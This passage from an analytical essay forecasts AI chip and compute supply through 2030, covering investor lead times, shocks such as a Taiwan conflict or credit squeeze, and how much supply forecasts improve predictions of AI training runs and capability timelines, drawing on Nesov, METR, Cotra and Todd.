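They then applied this to OpenAI, which they thought had about $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth rate held steady, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion, 67 times as much, in 5.3 years, or late 2030 counting from mid-2025.

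A simple rule reproduces the later date in the essay. Suppose investors fund one 2.2-fold increase per lead time, and the lead time starts at one year and grows by *k* years for each tenfold increase in compute. The time needed for *x* tenfold increases is then

*T* = (*x* + *kx*²/2) ÷ log₁₀ 2.2.

For a trillion dollars, *x* is 1.82. If *k* is one year, *T* is 10.2 years, which matches the essay's date of around 2035. The delay is much longer than the 1.8 years added to the lead time because every earlier round takes longer too.

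| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Years to a trillion dollars | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | 7.0 | Mid-2032 |
| 8 months | 8.6 | Early 2034 |
| 12 months | 10.2 | Late 2035 |

Edelman and Ho are unsure how large the effect is. They give about a year per tenfold increase in one passage and eight months in another, and say that four months is plausible. They also accept that investors might learn to predict returns without waiting for deployment, perhaps from better benchmarks, and that builders could save time by applying for permits before they have funding. On the other hand, they may have missed some bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train workers. Their claim covers only a company's total compute. For another year or two, AI companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year by giving training a larger share of the total.

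The argument's weakest assumption is that investors wait for one project to finish before starting the next. If they start the next one earlier, longer lead times only mean they have to decide sooner, and growth need not slow. The steepest increase in the table also comes from the new fab, but an AI company doesn't have to order a fab and then wait for it. TSMC started paying for its 2028 and 2029 capacity in 2026, well before customers usually place firm orders for wafers.

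So far, investors haven't waited. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments and OpenAI's leases in Ohio, where the first buildings are due in 2028, are far larger than a cautious first investment. Returns have also come quickly. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone, and think it would have added more with more compute.

How much compute the leading companies have also gives a rough test. By the end of 2026, the steady trend would raise OpenAI's yearly spending on compute from $15 billion to $49 billion, and the version with one-year delays would raise it to $40 billion. Patel expected Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts by then, which would cost $50 billion to $78 billion a year to rent. Rent is the fairer comparison because the essay estimates growth from yearly spending. Patel's range is above both figures, but it is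 a forecast for a different company, and the two projections are still close at that point. By the end of 2029 they will differ by a factor of 3.3, so Edelman and Ho could still turn out to be right if investors lose patience after 2027.

### Shocks that can break even a short forecast

Some events could make a one-year forecast badly wrong no matter how well the forecaster knows the fabs. Lead times help estimate how large the effect of such an event would be, but not how likely the event is.

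A conflict over Taiwan would have the largest effect. Data centres install chips about three months after the designer sells them, so if Taiwan stopped producing and shipping chips on 1 January 2027, the chips already on their way would supply about 8 of the 32 gigawatts forecast for the year. Inventories would add some. TSMC's Arizona plants could not make up the difference, because they make only a small part of the company's output and, as Stratechery noted in January, their chips go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing.

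Stratechery suggests that the destruction of TSMC's fabs could become more likely if only the United States had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage. China would then have a reason to destroy the fabs, and could do so with missiles, without an invasion. Stratechery doesn't estimate the probability.

Export controls are very likely to change, but with a small effect on total supply. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, required licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and moved to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026. That is about one major change a year. In 2022 Wei initially expected the effect on TSMC to be "limited and manageable". As long as other buyers are waiting, new rules mostly change who gets the chips, though chips already made for one market can be left unsold, as the H20 was. Controls on chipmaking tools take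 longer to affect supply because they mainly reduce the capacity that China can open years later.

Energy is a more ordinary worry. In January, Wei said that electricity in Taiwan concerned him more than electricity for data centres. A few months later, Taiwan's state power company planned to restart two coal-fired generators because conflict in the Middle East threatened its supply of liquefied natural gas, Taipei Times reported. TSMC's revenue still rose 12% in the second quarter. Such threats may be fairly common, but they reduce chip supply only if the backup power also fails.

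The effect would depend on how long the fabs were down. Each month without production removes about 8% of a year's output, and the bottom of the illustrative range for 2027 is 16% below the central estimate. Supply would stay within the range after a stoppage of up to two months if nothing else went wrong. The same arithmetic applies to losing a material used to make every wafer. Losing something used only in new tools, such as Zeiss's mirrors for EUV machines, would leave existing fabs running and reduce supply a few years later.

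A credit squeeze is probably much more likely than a war, since chip downturns happen regularly. An analyst told TSMC's Wei in January that this upturn had already lasted longer than usual, and in October another asked the company about recent funding problems and the risk of building too much. Wei describes the big cloud companies as "very rich", but AI start-ups and smaller cloud companies depend on lenders and investors.

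If only those weaker buyers ran out of money, others could buy their chips and total supply would hardly change. The slump of 2023 is a rough guide to what would happen if all buyers cut back. A 21% fall would reduce the 2027 forecast to about 25 gigawatts, just below the bottom of its range. The effect would also last, because suppliers would cut their own spending. TSMC's spending fell by 16% in 2023 and did not pass its 2022 level until 2025.

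The illustrative forecast assumes that demand keeps exceeding supply and leaves out all of these shocks. This makes little difference to the range for 2027. If, for illustration, each year had a 3% chance of a shock large enough to push supply far below the range, the bottom of the 80% range for 2027 would fall only from about 27.1 to 26.5 gigawatts.

The chance of a shock accumulates, though, reaching 11.5% over the four years to the end of 2030. An 80% range leaves 10% of outcomes below it, so if supply had not recovered by then, the bottom of the range for 2030 would be whatever the industry could produce after a disaster. That number would not be useful for understanding fabs or EUV tools, so it makes sense to forecast supply without shocks. But the forecaster has to state the conditions next to the number: 51 to 160 gigawatts in 2030 if demand holds up and there is no war, long stoppage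 or financial crisis. Otherwise, readers will assume that the 80% range covers those risks too.

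## What supply forecasts add to AI timelines, and what machine learning expertise adds

Most people who ask how many AI chips will exist in 2028 want to know what AI will be able to do by then. The last premise in the argument for predictability is that knowing the chip supply helps to forecast this. It helps a lot in forecasting the size of training runs, but very little in forecasting when AI will reach some distant capability, because the other steps between chips and capabilities are much more uncertain than the number of chips.

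### The steps from chips to a capability

The compute that goes into one training run is

world stock × company's share × fraction used for the run × operations per second × utilisation × duration.

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Researchers multiply training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute". *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gives an example. If a new model uses twice the compute of an older one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. In this framework, a capability arrives when effective compute reaches the amount that capability requires.

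| Step | Who is best placed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute | Hardware specialists |
| One company's share | People who follow contracts and funding |
| Split between research and serving customers | The company itself; economists can estimate demand |
| Size, length and utilisation of a training run | Machine learning engineers |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Machine learning researchers |
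| Effective compute the capability needs | Machine learning researchers, though nobody knows it well |

Hardware knowledge is enough to fill in the top row and helps with the next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably still brings the total to less than half. Chip ownership records are a poor guide to these shares because, as Epoch AI notes, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, and Google DeepMind gets only part of Google's fleet.

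Outsiders know little about how an AI company divides its compute among different uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish this, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. If other labs published their allocations every quarter, forecasters would have data where they now mostly guess.

A company's compute can also grow faster than the world's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, points out that leading companies can keep increasing their compute in the near term by taking a larger share of the chips, even though fabs take years to build. It cites an estimate that a single company owns 10% to 40% of the world's data centre AI chips at any time.

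If the world stock grows 2.5-fold a year and a company's share of it grows by half each year, the company's compute grows 3.75-fold a year. A company that starts with a 12.5% share has 42% after three years, which is above the top of that range. Once its share stops growing, its compute can grow only 2.5-fold a year. A forecaster watching only total supply would not see this sharp slowdown.

### How much a better supply forecast helps

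Estimates of the compute a capability needs can differ by so much that it is easier to work in powers of ten. Suppose the estimate for some capability has a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, which is a factor of about 32 in either direction. Suppose also that the forecast of supply has a standard deviation of a factor of 3, or 0.48 powers of ten. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is

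√(1.5² + 0.48²) ≈ 1.57.

Now suppose a hardware specialist cuts the supply error to a factor of 1.25, or 0.10 powers of ten. The combined error becomes √(1.5² + 0.10²) ≈ 1.50. (If 3 and 1.25 are 80% ranges instead, the improvement is from 1.55 to 1.50.)

To convert this into time, the forecaster needs a growth rate for effective compute. *Slowdown After 2028* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) estimates that the raw compute of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 12-fold a year, or 1.09 powers of ten. At that rate, the extra knowledge about fabs, memory and power in the better supply forecast reduces the standard deviation of the date by less than a month, from about 17.3 months to 16.5.

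The 1.5 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Uncertainty in the compute needed (powers of ten) | Total error, supply known to a factor of 3 | Total error, supply known to a factor of 1.25 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.57 | 1.50 | 4% |
| 1.0 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 57% |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 80% |

The upper rows roughly fit a milestone like "AI that can do any remote job", where experts disagree enormously about what it would take. The lower rows fit smaller steps, such as how well a company's next model will do on a test its current models have nearly mastered. Knowing whether the company will have the chips in March or September matters a good deal for forecasting these smaller steps.

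### The largest training run in 2028

Some questions about AI, such as how large a training run a company could carry out in early 2028, don't depend on how much compute a capability needs. The size of possible training runs matters to governments because some AI rules apply only above a compute threshold.

The world stock at the start of 2028 should be about 100 million H100e, if the estimates for the end of 2026 and the illustrative forecast for 2027 are roughly right. Of the other central estimates below, the utilisation and duration are Nesov's, and the rest are assumptions.

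| Factor | Central estimate | Error either way |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 100 million H100e | 1.25 with a good supply forecast, 3 without |
| Company's share | 15% | 1.5 |
| Fraction used for the run | 50% | 1.5 |
| Utilisation and duration | 40% for 3.5 months | 1.3 |

The run would use 7.5 million H100e. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision Nesov uses, so the total is about 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations. That is about 1,400 times his estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

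If supply is known only to within a factor of 3, the combined error is a factor of 3.5, and the run could use anywhere from 0.8 to 9.8 × 10²⁸ operations. Knowing supply to within a factor of 1.25 cuts the combined error to a factor of about 2 and narrows the range to 1.4–5.4 × 10²⁸. That nearly halves the error on a log scale, and most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about how one company will use its chips.

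The same arithmetic can test claims about what is possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that chip production could support training runs with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, well above the 10,000-fold increase that current trends imply. On Nesov's assumptions, a run that size needs about 540 million H100e for three and a half months. The illustrative forecast adds 233 gigawatts from 2027 through 2030. At the ratio of H100e to gigawatts projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028, that is about 530 million H100e.

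So a single company would need nearly every AI chip made in four years. Longer runs, lower-precision arithmetic or better chips would reduce the number needed, but probably not to a share one company could get. The 10,000-fold run needs a tenth as many chips, about 54 million, which looks feasible. Machine learning expertise provides the utilisation figure in this estimate, but not the number of chips that will be made.

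### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov's essay makes the best-known argument that compute growth, and AI progress with it, will slow sharply towards the end of the decade. He lists the largest training systems at two-year intervals. The table's last column converts his figures into H100e at 16-bit precision.

| Year | System | Operations in a training run | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100s, for GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7,200 |
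| 2024 | About 100,000 H100s | 3 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene | 4 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 million |
| 2028 | A $140 billion system, if anyone builds it | 5 × 10²⁸ | 15 million |

Compute grows because each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much every year and companies spend about 2.35 times as much on each year's largest system as on the previous year's. If spending keeps growing at that rate, a 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thinks "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has become far more useful by then. When spending levels off, compute growth falls to 1.4-fold a year. In this account, training compute grows about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes another 22 years.

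His limit is money, and he doesn't estimate how many chips the industry can make. Forecasts of chip supply agree well with his figure for 2028. Fifteen million H100e is 15% of the stock expected at the start of that year, which is about the share OpenAI might use for all its work. A company with that share would have to stop serving its customers to train on that scale in January 2028, though the training would need a smaller share of the stock by December.

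A commenter on the essay prefers to start from chip production, and multiplies improvement in chips (1.35), growth in production (1.65) and growth in the largest run's share (1.5) to get about 3.3-fold a year. The first two rates are the ones Dean used. Once the share can't grow, the commenter expects production to grow 1.3-fold and chips to improve 1.2-fold a year, which makes 1.56-fold against Nesov's 1.4. That difference shortens the next 2,000-fold increase from 22 or 23 years to 17. At twofold a year it would take 11. Nesov's dates therefore depend heavily on long-run supply growth, which nobody can forecast well, and much less on anything known about 2027.

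His condition about usefulness matters more than the arithmetic. He called a $140 billion system "borderline plausible" in 2025, but by August 2026 Nvidia was guaranteeing a site in Ohio whose chips alone would cost more than that. Investors pay for such sites because they expect the AI to earn money, and whether it will depends partly on how capable the models become. To forecast supply in 2030, a hardware specialist therefore needs a view about AI capabilities, which both depend on supply and affect it.

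Nesov also gives two reasons from machine learning why more compute might stop producing better models. Data on wafer supply can't help evaluate either one. Many large models now activate only a small part of their network for each word, which saves compute but requires more text. He calculates that training such a model efficiently with 5 × 10²⁸ operations could take 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest datasets companies had disclosed when he wrote held 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating the data helps, but with diminishing returns. He also doubts that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, would add much that the underlying model couldn't already do.

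Later evidence counts against the doubt about reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete is growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024.

### What happens to progress if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to calculate how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

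Their model starts from two assumptions. The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* times algorithmic efficiency *A*. And algorithms improve according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ,

where *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent on *A* lets new ideas become harder to find as algorithms get better. In the long run, *A* then grows λ/β times as fast as *E* in percentage terms. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, then

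growth of *Y* = γ (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute,

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. They take γ to be constant, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

They tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained in much the same way. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line over about four powers of ten, though it levelled off slightly at the top. A common slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. They call this consistent with the theory but not decisive, which seems fair given that they tested only two families.

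The table applies their rule to different growth rates. It uses their observation that OpenAI's research compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate.

| Growth of a company's compute | Where the rate comes from | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | The trend to 2025 | 7 months |
| 2.5-fold | World growth since 2024, with a constant share | 9 months |
| 1.9-fold | Illustrative forecast for 2027–2030, if each gigawatt provides 1.35 times more compute every year | 13 months |
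| 1.4-fold | Nesov's rate after spending levels off | 25 months |

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projection, in which compute grows at close to the past rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In their forecast, this slowdown delays AI that can do month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. If the AI must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the time before them falls after growth slows.

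The strongest case that supply matters is that two people who agree about everything in machine learning could differ by years on when AI will manage month-long tasks, if one expects compute to grow 2.5-fold and the other 1.4-fold. But their difference comes from growth rates after 2028, and supply is predictable to within a factor of 1.5 only until about 2029 or early 2030.

A slowdown in compute growth might also take time to affect AI progress. Another commenter on Nesov's essay guesses that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies would still be learning to use the compute they had. Whitfill and colleagues, however, think algorithmic progress adjusts within months. If the commenter is closer to right, a supply forecast for 2028 is relevant to capabilities for several years afterwards.

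Recent progress is hard to reconcile with the model, though. If the time horizon grows 10-fold a year, research compute should be growing about that fast. With world supply growing 2.5-fold a year, a company would have to quadruple its share every year to keep up. Starting from 12.5%, it would need half the world's compute after one year and twice the world's compute after two. Companies can move compute into research from other uses, but not for long. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. The faster pace would then be a one-off gain from a new way of using chips, which a forecaster needs to know machine learning to anticipate.

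Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might change the economy, includes the effect of AI capabilities on compute supply. Investment builds up effective compute, which is split between training better models and running more copies of them. Together these determine which tasks AI can automate. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute. Users can change the assumptions at each stage.

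GATE represents fabs and power connections with an adjustment cost that makes adding compute quickly more expensive. This only roughly captures the main effect of lead times, because a high enough payoff can justify almost any cost in the model, even though no payoff could get wafers next year from a fab that nobody has started building. Adding explicit lead times could therefore improve the model's results for the next two or three years, while the adjustment cost may be good enough over ten or twenty years. The standard version also assumes a planner who foresees how well AI will work, although an optional extension lets investors learn as they go. GATE models machine learning more simply than the economy, leaving out data and reducing all algorithmic progress to a single number.

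### What chip counts miss

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) suggests, from evidence inside the company, that AI progress sped up for reasons that have little to do with the number of chips. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help with research, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

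World supply gave no hint of this, since it grew about as fast in the year to mid-2026 as Epoch AI's trend since 2024.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

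Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in research itself. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three for the total to reach four. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has sped up by a factor of two to three.

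Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling progress requires four or nine times the labour. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks AI may now have to multiply the staff's research labour by about 10. Anthropic staff informally estimate about 12.

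As a rough calculation, suppose a capability needs three more powers of ten of effective compute. At 1.09 powers of ten a year, it is 2.7 years away. If that pace doubles, it is 1.4 years away, about 16 months sooner. A chip supply forecast that is off by a factor of 1.25 moves the date by only one month at the old pace and about two weeks at the new one.

Not everyone agrees that compute played such a small part. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

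software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With research compute unchanged, a tenfold increase in labour makes progress 3.5 times faster. If research compute also triples, a fourfold increase in labour produces the same speed-up. When Tadepalli accounts for extra research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

If he is right, chips matter more than METR's headline suggests, and rules that limit research compute would slow progress more. But Anthropic could have moved the relevant chips into research from other work, and counts of world supply don't show such transfers. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but that is a different part of the budget from research compute.

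The underlying question is how far more research labour can make up for less compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only input that matters for research, so a supply slowdown delays everything. They say their forecast fails if AI research labour begins to drive progress by itself. In Greenblatt's equation, labour can compensate for missing compute, but each further increase in speed takes a larger increase in labour. How useful supply forecasts are for timelines therefore depends on an unsettled machine learning question.

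METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. On that timetable, most of the chips would come from wafers that TSMC has already made or allocated. Supply would therefore be about as predictable as it ever gets, but a supply forecast would hardly help to predict when superintelligence arrives.

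### Who forecasts what well

Machine learning expertise hasn't produced reliable dates either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

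The largest forecasting error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

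Forecasters did much better in a survey that Epoch AI reviewed. The median respondent expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 12 or 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026.

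Converting errors into time makes chip forecasts comparable with capability forecasts. Dean's forecast of 2025 chip production was too low by a factor of 1.28, or about three months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more than three years too slow. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because FrontierMath was one of Todd's two clear misses and his other forecasts fell within his ranges. But the gap is wide enough that supply is very probably easier to forecast.

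Chip designers produced more compute in 2025 than Dean expected in the forecast that accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, yet Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. METR's later assessment, as Mowshowitz reads it, put the acceleration of research several months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who had adjusted the scenario's dates by chip counts alone would have moved them earlier, which was the wrong direction for most of that time.

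This evidence does not show whether hardware specialists forecast compute better than other people. Todd compared superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself, mainly on capabilities and revenue, and did not score hardware specialists separately.

Machine learning experts can forecast supply. Nesov got close to the physical estimate for 2028 using little more than published prices and chip specifications, and anyone can now use Epoch AI's counts. But people don't learn how long a cleanroom takes to build by training models. The commenter who expected a delay before progress slowed also expected fab capacity to run short around 2028, but added, "I don't know the exact numbers," which a hardware specialist can supply.

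Hardware specialists, in turn, can estimate how many chips Anthropic will receive, but not whether it will use them to serve customers or to run ten times as many experiments. For both hardware and machine learning specialists, access to internal data may also matter more than expertise. Mowshowitz points out that data from public models alone could show a single jump in Anthropic's progress and otherwise no change of pace, whereas the internal models show a lasting acceleration. Greenblatt, who had studied the question closely, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

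A fair test would be to ask hardware specialists, AI researchers and superforecasters the same questions on the same day. Some questions should concern only supply, such as the world stock of H100e at the end of 2027. Others should each go one step further, first to the compute OpenAI uses, then to its largest training run, and then to the time horizon of the resulting model. If hardware specialists are best at forecasting the stock but not OpenAI's compute use, their knowledge is useful mainly as an input to other people's forecasts.
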